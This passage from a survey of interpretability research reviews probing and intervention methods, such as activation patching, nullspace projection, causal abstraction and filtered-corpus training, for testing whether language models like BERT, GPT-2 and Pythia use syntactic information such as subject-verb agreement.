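When Tucker and colleagues changed activations using a probe that predicts distances in the syntax tree, the plural structure made plural verbs more likely. The effect was significant in layers 6 to 14 of the 24-layer BERT and in some other layers. A probe that predicts each word's depth in the tree produced no consistent changes. None of the probes had a clear effect on a version of BERT trained to answer questions, although all of them recovered structure well from that model too. Tucker and colleagues suggested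 that this model might not use syntax.

A year later, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues overturned both negative results in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022). They pointed out that if a model stores the same information twice, a probe may learn to read one copy while the model uses the other. An edit based on that probe then changes the copy the model doesn't use. They found signs of such duplication in BERT. By their estimate, the first half of each activation contained 2.2 units of information about a word's depth in the tree, the second half 2.6, and the two together only 2.7.

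To solve this, they hid a random part of the activation from the probe at each training step, so that it had to learn to use all the copies. Edits based on these probes had larger effects. Those based on depth probes now changed BERT's predictions, and the question-answering model's answers changed to match the new structure. Giving that model the correct structure also made its answers more accurate on questions like "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?"

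Two other models, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, still showed no effect, and their predictions never moved by more than one percentage point. Perhaps they don't use sentence structure, but the question-answering model had also shown no effect a year earlier, so how much a null result shows depends on the probe used to make the edit.

### Copying activations from one run to another

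Activation patching doesn't need a probe at all. A researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They then copy an activation from the source run, s, into the same place in the target run, t. For token i at layer l:

h_t(i, l) ← h_s(i, l)

The later layers then run on the mixed activations. If copying the activation at "cabinet" from the "keys" sentence makes the model switch from "is" to "are", something in that activation affects the choice of verb. The two inputs have to match closely, because patching copies the whole activation, including anything in it that reflects other differences between the sentences.

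An intervention can also be powerful enough to make the model produce almost anything. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) controls for this by keeping the sentences the same but requiring the intervention to produce arbitrary words instead of the correct verb forms. An intervention that works by changing grammatical number should fail at this task.

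*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* used activation patching in its counting experiments to find information that probes had largely missed. The model was a 12-layer transformer trained to count between one and ten black shapes in an image, with 100% accuracy on its training and test images. It divides each image into patches and computes an activation for each patch. It also has a summary token, which collects information from the whole image and provides the answer.

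In one test, the source image contained shapes A and B, and the target image contained only A. A looked the same in both images. When the researchers copied the activation at A from the source to the target in the middle layers, the model's answer changed from one to two. Copying in the other direction changed it from two to one. The activation at A must therefore have contained some information about what else was in the image.

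Probes at the shapes did poorly in those layers and well in the final ones, where patching no longer worked. Similarly, probes could read the count from the summary token by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the last ones. The researchers suggest that the model is still moving information from the shapes to the summary token in the middle layers and has finished by the end.

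The weak probe and strong patching results may be compatible. The probe had to identify the exact number out of ten, while the patching test needed only enough information to move the answer between one and two. Copying the activation of one shape from an image with three shapes into a version that contained only that shape raised the answer to two, but never to three. So the middle layers may encode something rough, such as the presence of other shapes, which is enough to change the answer but not to give the count.

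### A task with a known solution

Nobody knows exactly which calculations a language model needs for agreement. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) avoided this problem in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* by training small transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as "([{}])". Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so after "([{" the only closing bracket allowed is "}".

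The depth of a string is the number of brackets still open, so the depths in the example are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the four hardest versions of the task, which had 20 to 40 kinds of bracket and up to 18 levels of nesting, a linear probe explained 71% to 89% of the variation in depth. Removing the depth direction from the activations didn't lower the models' accuracy at all. (Accuracy here means choosing the right closing bracket when its partner is at least ten positions back.)

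The models used attention to find the matching open bracket. At the position where a bracket had to close, the second of their two layers directed about 98% of its attention to that open bracket. When Sharma and colleagues blocked that one link, accuracy fell by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random link.

This clearly shows that the link is necessary, but the conclusion about depth needs more care. A model can choose the right kind of closing bracket without knowing the depth if it can find the last open bracket. Depth determines whether a string can end, which requires a depth of zero, and whether it can open another bracket, which it can't do at the maximum depth. The accuracy score doesn't measure these decisions, and the models may use depth for them.

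The results for distance, the number of links between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs, are also less clear than the main claim suggests. With 64 numbers per activation, removing up to eight of the directions that encode distance lowered performance by no more than 1.5 percentage points on average, but removing 16 lowered it by 32 points and removing 32 by 46. Removing random directions lowered it more, by 63 points for 16 directions and 75 for 32. Sharma and colleagues take this as further evidence that the predictions don't depend on distance. But the comparison shows only that the distance directions matter less than typical directions, which may matter a great deal.

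Another of their experiments suggests that the models do use the directions that the probes found. Attention compares two vectors, a query from the token that receives information and a key from each token that might supply it. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the model lost most of its attention to the matching bracket, a drop of 0.78 to 0.89. They accept that these directions help the model find the bracket. Removing the directions from the activations may have had so little effect because it happened too late. The probes used activations from the final layer, and if the removal also took place there, as the description suggests, the model had already computed its attention.

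Sharma and colleagues also used patching. They changed the type of an open bracket so that the model closed it wrongly, then copied in activations from the original run at the closing position. Copying activations from before the second layer's attention never corrected the answer, while copying them from after it always did. They point out that copying from after the attention had to work, because the rest of the calculation at that position depends only on the restored activation. The failure of the earlier copying shows that the type of bracket hadn't yet reached the closing position.

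Training can produce different solutions to the same task. Another model, trained in the same way from a different random starting point, was about as accurate but found the matching bracket with its first layer. Solutions also varied in a simple agreement task, in which four small transformers had to match a verb to its subject across up to three attractors. When Sharma and colleagues blocked the second layer's link from verb to subject, three did no better than guessing. The fourth failed only with the link blocked in both layers.

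All these models are tiny. The largest bracket model has about 138,000 parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as the smallest language model in Agarwal and colleagues' comparison. Both tasks also depend on finding a single earlier token, which a single attention link can do. In the BERT agreement results, number reached the verb mostly through other words, which suggests that larger models trained on ordinary text spread the computation more widely.

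### Probe directions in larger models

A probe's direction can mix parts that the model uses with parts that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate the two in the nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They instructed the model to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a probe to detect truth. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and separately by how much a small change in them affected the model's preference for "true" or "false".

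The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features. Removing shared features changed 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, so it isn't surprising that these had the largest effect. The more useful finding is that most of the features closest to the probe's direction had little influence. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the effects were closer, at 12% for shared features and 8.5% for the probe's own. The probe's own features still had considerably more effect than random ones.

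In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) asked when in training a readable direction begins to affect the output. Xun tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. The tasks were simple contrasts between possible answers, not tests of grammar. After only 1,000 training steps, probes could read the relevant variable almost perfectly in every model. But adding the probe's direction to the activations had no clear effect on the answer in 43 of the 48 model-stage pairs. In four early cases it pushed the answer the wrong way, and in one case it helped, but the improvement was gone by the next saved stage.

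With 48 comparisons, about two would pass Xun's threshold by chance, so the single success means little. The null results are more consistent, and stronger pushes didn't change them. A smaller replication with OLMo 2 models gave similar results, but it covered only two model sizes, so its verdict could be no stronger than "weak" under Xun's rules. The study tested only one kind of edit, at one layer at a time. Its results show that a direction good for reading a variable is often poor for changing the answer, but the models may still use the variable in some other form.

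## What interventions leave undecided

Removing grammatical number from a model's activations doesn't settle whether the model uses it. The model might still write "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" even if it normally uses number, or start writing "is" even if it doesn't.

### When an edit has no effect

Iterative nullspace projection removes only what a linear probe can find, so the edit may have missed information about grammatical number stored in another form. Suppose that two entries in an activation are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for plural subjects and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for singular ones. No straight line separates the two groups, and both average (0, 0), so the procedure could stop without removing anything. A later layer could still recover the grammatical number by checking whether the two signs match.

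Switching off one component may also change nothing because redundant pathways compensate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes such cases, which researchers call the hydra effect. If grammatical number reaches the verb through both "to" and "cabinet", and either route is enough, the model's output will change only if number is removed from both. Testing combinations would reveal this, but 20 components have more than a million possible combinations.

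Redundancy also makes "used" hard to define. If a model encodes a property in two places and changing either copy alone makes no difference, neither copy counts as used, although the model needs at least one of them. A null result is therefore evidence about one edit in one place, and only weak evidence about whether the model uses the property at all.

### When the output changes for another reason

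An edit can change the output by damaging information other than its target. In ordinary text, the noun nearest the verb usually has the same number as the subject. A probe for the nearest noun's number may therefore rely partly on the subject's number, and an edit based on that probe would remove some information about both.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can rely on other features even when the target property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof covers linear classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Logistic probes approach the same solution if they train for long enough on data that a straight boundary can separate.

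In this invented example, the first number in each activation depends only on the subject and the second only on the nearest noun. The model chooses a plural verb when the first number is positive, so the nearest noun does not affect the verb.

| Subject | Nearest noun | Activation | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | Plural | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Singular | Plural | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Singular | Singular | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
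| Plural | Singular | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A probe for the nearest noun could classify all four activations correctly using only the second number in each, with a margin of 1. A probe with weights (1, 1) also classifies all four correctly and has a margin of 1.41, so training selects that one instead. Removing the (1, 1) direction turns two of the activations into (0, 0), and the model can no longer choose a verb for those sentences. A researcher who saw this drop in accuracy would wrongly conclude that the model used the nearest noun's grammatical number.

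To test this in practice, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which a chosen property never varied, so the classifiers had no reason to use it and removing it should have made no difference. One classifier, based on RoBERTa, judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and the property was the presence of words like "nobody" and "never". Removing the property eventually reduced this classifier's accuracy to chance whenever the property was correlated with the right answer in the data used for the removal. In a simpler artificial task, stopping the removal early left a classifier that had begun to depend on the property.

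Some of the damage in amnesic probing comes from removing many directions, and Elazar and colleagues controlled for this by removing equally many random ones. Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that the method will falsely report that models use a property is therefore too sweeping. But removing random directions is unlikely to damage correlated information as much as removing the directions found by a probe that has partly learned it. The control can't rule out that some of the damage Elazar and colleagues attributed to part of speech came from losing something related to it.

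Reversing a property doesn't solve this problem either. An edit meant to reverse the nearest noun's number might also reverse the subject's, and the model would then produce the wrong verb that the researchers had predicted. This is why it mattered that Ravfogel and colleagues learned their relative-clause directions from past-tense sentences, whose verbs didn't show number.

An edit may also favour one answer regardless of the property. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features that a truth probe shared with the model's own ranking, the model still answered "true" or "false" every time, so the edit hadn't simply broken it. But in a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "true" to "false". This consistency is evidence of causal control, as they argue, but it is weaker evidence that the model was using a representation of truth, because a bias towards the word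 "false" would produce the same pattern.

### Measuring the quality of an edit

Researchers can check an edit before they interpret its effect. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured two things: whether an edit fully changed the target property, which they call completeness, and whether it left other properties alone, which they call selectivity. (This is not the selectivity of Hewitt and Liang, which compares a probe's accuracy on real and random labels.)

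The researchers used BERT and the Wikipedia agreement sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected. The edits targeted the subject's number and were meant to leave alone the number of another noun just before the verb. To read both properties, the researchers trained separate validation probes, which had no part in making the edits, on data in which the two properties were independent.

Let d be the distance between two sets of probabilities. For a property with two values, d is just the change in the probability of one of them. The scores for an edit that reverses number are:

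completeness = 1 − d(probabilities after the edit, target probabilities)

selectivity = 1 − d(probabilities after the edit, probabilities before it) / m

Completeness uses the validation probe for the subject, and selectivity uses the probe for the other noun. The constant m is the largest possible change from the starting probabilities. If an edit should make the subject plural and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 90%, completeness is 0.9. If the other noun's probability of being plural falls from 80% to 60%, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 0.75. An edit that changes nothing has perfect selectivity, so Canby and colleagues combine the two scores in a harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S), which they call reliability. In this example it is 0.82.

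For an edit that removes number, the target is a probability of 50% for each value. The score then uses 2d in place of d, so that it still runs from 0 to 1. The table shows results for four methods at BERT's last layer, each at its most reliable setting:

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reversal, as in the relative-clause study | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
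| Reversal guided by a nonlinear probe (best of three versions) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Removal by iterative nullspace projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Removal by a method that seeks the fewest directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The linear reversal used the same classifiers as the nullspace projection, so the large difference in their effects comes from how each method changed the activations. BERT chose the right verb 98.6% of the time before the edit, and nearly always chose the wrong one after the linear reversal in most settings. More reliable edits generally had larger effects on BERT's choices.

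The nonlinear reversals were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 of BERT, and the linear reversal was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may store grammatical number less linearly in its earlier layers. If so, studies that use only linear edits may underestimate how much BERT uses it in those layers.

The low scores for removal are harder to interpret. Swapping "boy" for "boys" reverses number, but English has no version of "boy" without number, so no real sentence corresponds to an activation with number removed. The validation probes were not trained on such activations, and Canby and colleagues think this probably explains the low scores. BERT's later layers were not trained on them either, so their response may also be a poor guide to normal processing.

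Even an edit with a selectivity of 1 could damage something that nobody tested, because the study measured damage to only one other property. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that stronger edits tend to cause more collateral damage. Newer methods may improve this trade-off. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same scores to an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a small Pythia model, and reports that its own method was usually more reliable than three earlier ones in tests of agreement.

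### Matching a model to an algorithm

Changing one property and watching the output tests a single claim, while causal abstraction tests a whole account of how a model solves a task. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that researchers can read every weight and activation, so they already have all the low-level facts about a network, but they lack a description that is both faithful to it and simple enough to understand.

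For agreement, the description could be an algorithm with two steps:

1. Set N to the number of the subject.
2. Choose "are" if N is plural and "is" if N is singular.

Researchers match N to some part of the network, such as a direction v in the activation at the last word before the verb. They run the model on a base sentence and a source sentence, then copy only that part from the source run to the base run. If v has length one, the new activation is:

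h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

This is activation patching restricted to one direction, and its users call it an interchange intervention. If the match is right, the model should do whatever the algorithm does when N comes from the source sentence. Here are four swaps with invented results:

| Base sentence | Source sentence | N after the swap | Algorithm's verb | Model's verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
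| The keys to the cabinet | The key to the cabinet | Singular | is | is |
| The keys to the cabinet | The key to the cabinets | Singular | is | are |
| The key to the cabinets | The keys to the cabinet | Plural | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | The keys to the cabinets | Plural | are | are |

The model matches the algorithm in three of the four swaps, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 75%. The failure in the second row might mean that the direction also contains the grammatical number of "cabinets". A direction that had no effect would still score 25%, because the verb shouldn't change in the last swap.

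Researchers rarely know v in advance. A method called distributed alignment search trains v to make the model's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. Since v is trained, as a probe is, its success may depend partly on what it learned.

### Effects from dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that a trained direction can produce the predicted output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. It turns x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1, and adds the results:

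0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

The first number is disconnected, because it varies with the input but never affects the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero. The third passes the input on.

Now suppose that the network is processing the input 1, and a researcher replaces the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the one from a run on the input 5. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the disconnected first number differs between the two runs, and the replacement uses that difference to give the dormant second number a value that no input could have given it. This makes it look as if the direction contained the input, even though the third number hasn't changed.

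Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the smallest GPT-2 model. The task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to" with "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. They used distributed alignment search to find directions for whether the repeated name came first or second. One direction was in the main activation after layer 8, and the other was inside that layer's MLP, the step that transforms each token's vector separately. An earlier analysis of this task had found that the MLP contributed little.

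They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, using the difference in log probability between the two. A 100% reduction would make both names equally likely.

| Part copied from the other sentence | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
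| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the main activation | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer, but copying one direction within it greatly weakened that answer. This would be strange if the direction showed how the MLP normally contributes. Removing the part of the direction that the rest of the model ignores also eliminated most of the effect. An MLP expands each vector from 768 numbers to 3,072 and then compresses it again, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions don't affect the output. The direction in the main activation easily passed the same test, and Makelov and colleagues accept it as genuine.

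In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They see these effects as facts about how networks spread information across many units, and argue that ordinary activations will vary in directions that the next step ignores. They also argue that the test would reject good directions. In the tiny network, the third number's direction is (0, 0, 1), and its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the connected part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the third number's direction seems to fail the test even though it is responsible for the whole effect.

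That calculation uses the connected part at its reduced length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a direction of length one. With the length corrected, the output is 5 and the working direction passes. (Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the supposed illusion worse, which appears to be a mistake.) But the misleading direction also passes, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. The tiny network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that its labels are artificial, since rotating the hidden numbers can make the misleading direction look like the working one.

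The objection about measurement is stronger. Wu and colleagues note that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% right, and they would call that a failure to find anything. A large reduction in preference can leave every answer unchanged. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so each may move the model only part of the way to a different answer.

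The two sides largely agree on the facts about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, the main activation scored about 70% and the MLP about 4%, and they too concluded that the MLP contains hardly any information about name position. They would have rejected the MLP direction for its low accuracy alone. But studying a component that makes a partial contribution requires a graded measure, and anyone who uses one should also check what happens when they copy the whole component.

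### Any network and any algorithm

Distributed alignment search usually looks for straight directions, but causal abstraction allows researchers to use any reversible function, called an alignment map, to turn an activation into a new set of numbers. They would swap the numbers that represent the algorithm's variables, then reverse the map and continue running the model.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can match any network perfectly. Their proof makes five assumptions:

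- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

An absurd algorithm for agreement could first check whether the opening words of a sentence contain an even number of letters, and store the answer as E. It then chooses the right verb if E is correct for that sentence, and the wrong verb if it isn't. In normal use E is always correct, so the algorithm never makes a mistake. But if a researcher copies E from a sentence whose opening words have an odd number of letters to one where the number is even, the algorithm chooses the wrong verb. According to the theorem, under some alignment map, a model that is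 perfect at agreement behaves in exactly this way.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Every sentence has its own activation, so the map can use the activation to identify the sentence, as in a lookup table. It writes E in one place and keeps the other information it needs in the spare units. After a swap, these places contain a combination that the network would never produce, such as an even sentence with the E of an odd one. The map can turn that combination back into an activation that leads to the wrong verb, because the third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. In effect, the map runs the algorithm, and the network only has to keep sentences distinct and be able to produce each verb.

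Sutter and colleagues also trained maps in practice. In one task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. Two sensible algorithms fitted the early layers better than the last layer when the maps were linear, but fitted every layer almost perfectly when the maps were nonlinear. The most complex maps reached more than 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

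They then ran the two-name task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps matched a simple algorithm perfectly in untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. Linear maps came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

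The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new sentences. For one algorithm in the vector task, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps weren't powerful enough. When Sutter and colleagues tested maps on names that weren't used in training, accuracy was low. Testing on unfamiliar words can therefore expose a map that has memorised its training examples, as it can with probes. It isn't a complete safeguard, because the maps for the random networks in the vector task worked on inputs they hadn't seen in training.

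This brings back the old dispute about how complex a probe should be. A powerful map may perform the computation itself, while a linear map will miss anything the model stores nonlinearly, which may include grammatical number in BERT's earlier layers. Sutter and colleagues intuitively trust linear maps more, because the success of these maps rose with the model's own ability, but they admit that they can't justify this formally and recommend deciding case by case. A reasonable minimum is to report how well the same kind of map does on an untrained network. If it does equally well there, its success on the trained model is not evidence that the model has learned the algorithm.

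### When a decodable state is a representation

Researchers often say that a model "represents" number when they mean only that a probe can recover it. In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed a stricter standard with three criteria, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises. For grammatical number at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet", they would be:

- Information: the activation carries information about the number of the subject.
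- Use: the model uses that information to choose the verb.
- Misrepresentation: the activation could, in principle, be wrong about the subject's number.

A probe provides evidence for the first criterion and an intervention for the second. The third, less familiar criterion is that a representation can be mistaken. This distinguishes representing from carrying information on one traditional view, which holds that smoke carries information about a fire only if there is a fire. If a model writes "The keys to the cabinet is", and the part of its activation that normally controls the verb is in its "singular" state, it is natural to say that the model has misrepresented the subject. Harding includes this criterion because representation should help to explain success, and misrepresentation failure.

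*Representation in large language models* (2025) disagrees with Harding on two points. Harding's criteria depend on a particular task, so the same activation might count as a representation of number when the model chooses a verb but not during another task. The paper argues that this makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. It also leaves out the third criterion, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains behaviour on its own.

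On a weaker view, carrying information about something is enough to represent it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses a long philosophical tradition that explains representation this way, as when a thermometer carries information about temperature. If that tradition is right, a successful probe is direct evidence of representation, and no intervention is necessary.

The weaker view fits the word "encoded" well, but it sets a low bar for "represented". On this view, the information-theoretic argument of Pimentel and colleagues implies that even a network with random weights would represent as much grammar as BERT. Ravichander and colleagues' LSTM would also represent the irrelevant letter c. Both claims are acceptable if "represents" means only that the information is there, but then the word can't help explain why a model chose "are". For that, the information must also affect the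 choice. The best evidence of this in BERT is still the relative-clause experiment, where the edits produced the predicted error.

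## Building or training a model to find out what can be learned

Probes and interventions can show what a finished model encodes and uses, but not which part of its training was responsible. A model that writes "The keys to the cabinet are" may have learned agreement from thousands of subjects like "the keys to the cabinet", or it may have learned agreement from simpler sentences and extended it to these. Either way of learning could produce the same probabilities.

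Comparing finished models rarely helps, because models that differ in one respect usually differ in others. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, point out that newer models need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures could explain this, but developers have also been choosing training data that resemble the benchmarks more closely. To separate such causes, researchers have to change one part of the training, train again and compare:

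effect = E[score | changed training] − E[score | original training]

E is the average over repeated runs, since runs with different random starting weights give different scores. Few researchers can afford repeated runs of large models, so most use small ones. König and colleagues accept that such experiments measure a causal effect in the small models, but only larger experiments can show whether the effect also holds in large models.

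### Learning "a beautiful five days" without examples

English speakers can say "a beautiful five days", although "a" normally goes with a singular noun and the usual order is "five beautiful days". In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) asked whether a model could learn this pattern without seeing any examples of it. They used a 100-million-word collection from BabyLM, a competition to train models on about as much language as a child encounters. They found 2,448 examples of the pattern, in about 0.02% of the utterances. They deleted these, repeated other text to make up the difference, and trained 12-layer transformers from scratch.

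The test used 2,027 sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable, none of them in the training text. Each had four damaged versions, such as "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". To compare them, Misra and Mahowald scored the phrase C in its context:

score(C) = (1/|C|) log [P_model(C | preceding words) / P_frequency(C)]

P_frequency is the probability of C based only on how common its words are in the training text, and |C| is the length of C. The correction matters because editing a corpus also changes its word frequencies. The model was right only if the correct phrase scored higher than all four damaged ones.

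Models trained on the full text were right about 70% of the time, and those trained without the pattern were right 47% of the time. Removing the examples lowered accuracy by 23 points, but the models kept much of the ability. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, or one half to the fourth power, which assumes that the four comparisons are independent. They all involve the same correct phrase, so they are not independent, and a random ranking of the five phrases would put the correct one first 20% of the time. Even 47% is well above that. Models based on counts of two- or four-word sequences scored 0%.

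Another version of the corpus replaced every example with an order that English never uses, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text scored 37% on the invented order and about 43% on the real one. They learned more about the real order, which they had never encountered, than about the invented one in their training text, presumably because the rest of English supported only the real order.

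The search could have missed some real examples, though it found 17 of 18 in a sample checked by hand. To test the effect of a few hundred missed examples, Misra and Mahowald replaced 300 of the deleted examples with examples in invented word orders. The scores on both orders barely changed. The models trained without the pattern also matched a finer human preference by disfavouring phrases like "a blue five pencils", in which the adjective can describe only each pencil separately.

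To find out what the models had learned from instead, Misra and Mahowald removed related material as well:

| Also removed | Occurrences | Further effect on the missing pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| Phrases like "a few days" and "a couple bottles" | 55,373 | Large |
| These phrases, plus plural measures treated as singular ("6 months is a long time") | 62,744 | Large |
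| Enough text to make numerals as common as adjectives after "a" or "an" | 571,874 | Large |
| Random text | 571,874 | Small |

Removing the measure phrases hurt the models more than removing nine times as much random text, probably because these phrases teach the models to treat a plural amount as a single unit, which "a beautiful five days" also requires. The fourth result is less clear evidence of abstraction, because the same change strongly affected the models based on four-word counts. When the real examples stayed in the training text, removing related material had much less effect.

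Misra and Mahowald also tested the effect of variety by splitting the 2,448 examples into halves and training models on one half at a time. Models usually gave new examples higher scores when the half they were trained on contained more varied adjectives and nouns, but varied numerals made little difference.

One success like this refutes the claim that a model needs examples of a construction to learn it. It also shows that a transformer can generalise from related constructions, but not that larger models do so when examples are available. Llama 2 7B scored 83% on the same test, but no examples were removed from its training text, so it may have learned the construction directly from them.

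### Agreement without the difficult sentences

In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize* (2024), Patil, Jumelet and colleagues applied the method to 15 parts of BLiMP. They started with a corpus of about three million Wikipedia sentences and trained five LSTMs and five transformers on each version of it, each model with nearly 70 million parameters.

One filter removed sentences in which a prepositional phrase modifies the subject, as "to the cabinet" does in "The keys to the cabinet". Such phrases remained elsewhere, for example after objects. A model with a general rule for agreement could combine that rule with what it had learned about these phrases and correctly choose "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" over "A sketch of lights don't appear".

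*Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024), a thesis that covers the same experiments, reports that accuracy on these pairs fell by 7.9 points for the transformers and 23.2 for the LSTMs. Across all the constructions removed, the average drop on the matching tests was 4.6 points for transformers and 5.4 for LSTMs.

The agreement filter may not have removed all the direct evidence. Jumelet says it matched verbs whose subject contained a prepositional phrase. But the filter used Universal Dependencies, in which the subject of "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" attaches to the adjective "rusty", so a filter that worked exactly as described would miss that sentence.

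Accuracy also understates the effect of filtering because it ignores the margin. Filtering usually shrank the margin, but models that had strongly preferred the right sentence often still preferred it.

Removing the same sentences from the training text affected the two architectures differently. When Patil and colleagues removed sentences in which words like "ever" follow "only", as in "Only Bill would ever complain", transformers lost 29.3 points and LSTMs only 6.9, the reverse of the agreement result. The transformers were better at predicting ordinary text throughout, but not significantly better at generalising to the missing constructions. What a model can learn from indirect evidence therefore depends on its architecture as well as on the text.

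These experiments show that indirect evidence exists without identifying it. The method in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, which ranks training sentences by their influence, is an attempt to fill that gap. It starts from an estimate of what would happen without sentence i:

change in f ≈ (1/N) qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

Here f measures the model's errors on minimal pairs, and N is the number of training sentences. gᵢ describes how the weights affect the loss on sentence i, and q describes how they affect the loss on the pairs. H describes the curvature of the training loss. A sentence is influential if the weight changes it causes also strengthen the model's preference for grammatical sentences.

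Removing the most influential indirect sentences lowered performance by 3.2 to 44.4 points more than removing matched random ones, with a median of about 12. Many of the influential sentences shared part of the structure being tested. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" was influential for pairs that required "themselves" to agree with a subject containing a relative clause, though it has only the pronoun and no relative clause. Shared vocabulary explained little of the sentences' influence for agreement and most other categories.

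In the five cases with enough sentences to compare, removing 60,000 direct examples did less damage than removing the same number of indirect ones. But the researchers chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their influence, so this doesn't show that direct examples are less useful.

Removing the most helpful sentences also leaves training text that favours the wrong answer. On the test of "only", the original models scored 82%, and removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy by 42 points more than removing random text did. The resulting accuracy was roughly 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the models had acquired a preference for the wrong sentences. The paper suggests that such abilities are fragile, which seems right, but this is a harsher test than removing one construction.

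Models don't always learn from indirect evidence. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* cites several recent studies in which models generalised weakly or not at all.

### Models trained on as much text as a child hears

Large models might know rare constructions only because they are trained on far more text than any person could read. In *BabyLM's First Constructions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) tested eight models from the BabyLM competition, each trained on either 10 million or 100 million words. Children probably encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while RoBERTa was trained on about 30 billion.

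They hid one word of a construction at a time and recorded the probability that the model gave to it. For "He has not been put on trial, let alone found guilty", a model that knows the construction should give a high probability to "let" when it is hidden, and to "alone" when that is hidden instead. The table shows average probabilities, in percent, for the best BabyLM model at each size and the larger RoBERTa:

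| Training text | "let" / "alone" | "much" / "less" | Repeated noun around "upon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words (GPT-BERT) | 45 / 53 | 6 / 3 | 18 |
| 100 million words (GPT-BERT) | 95 / 94 | 62 / 52 | 81 |
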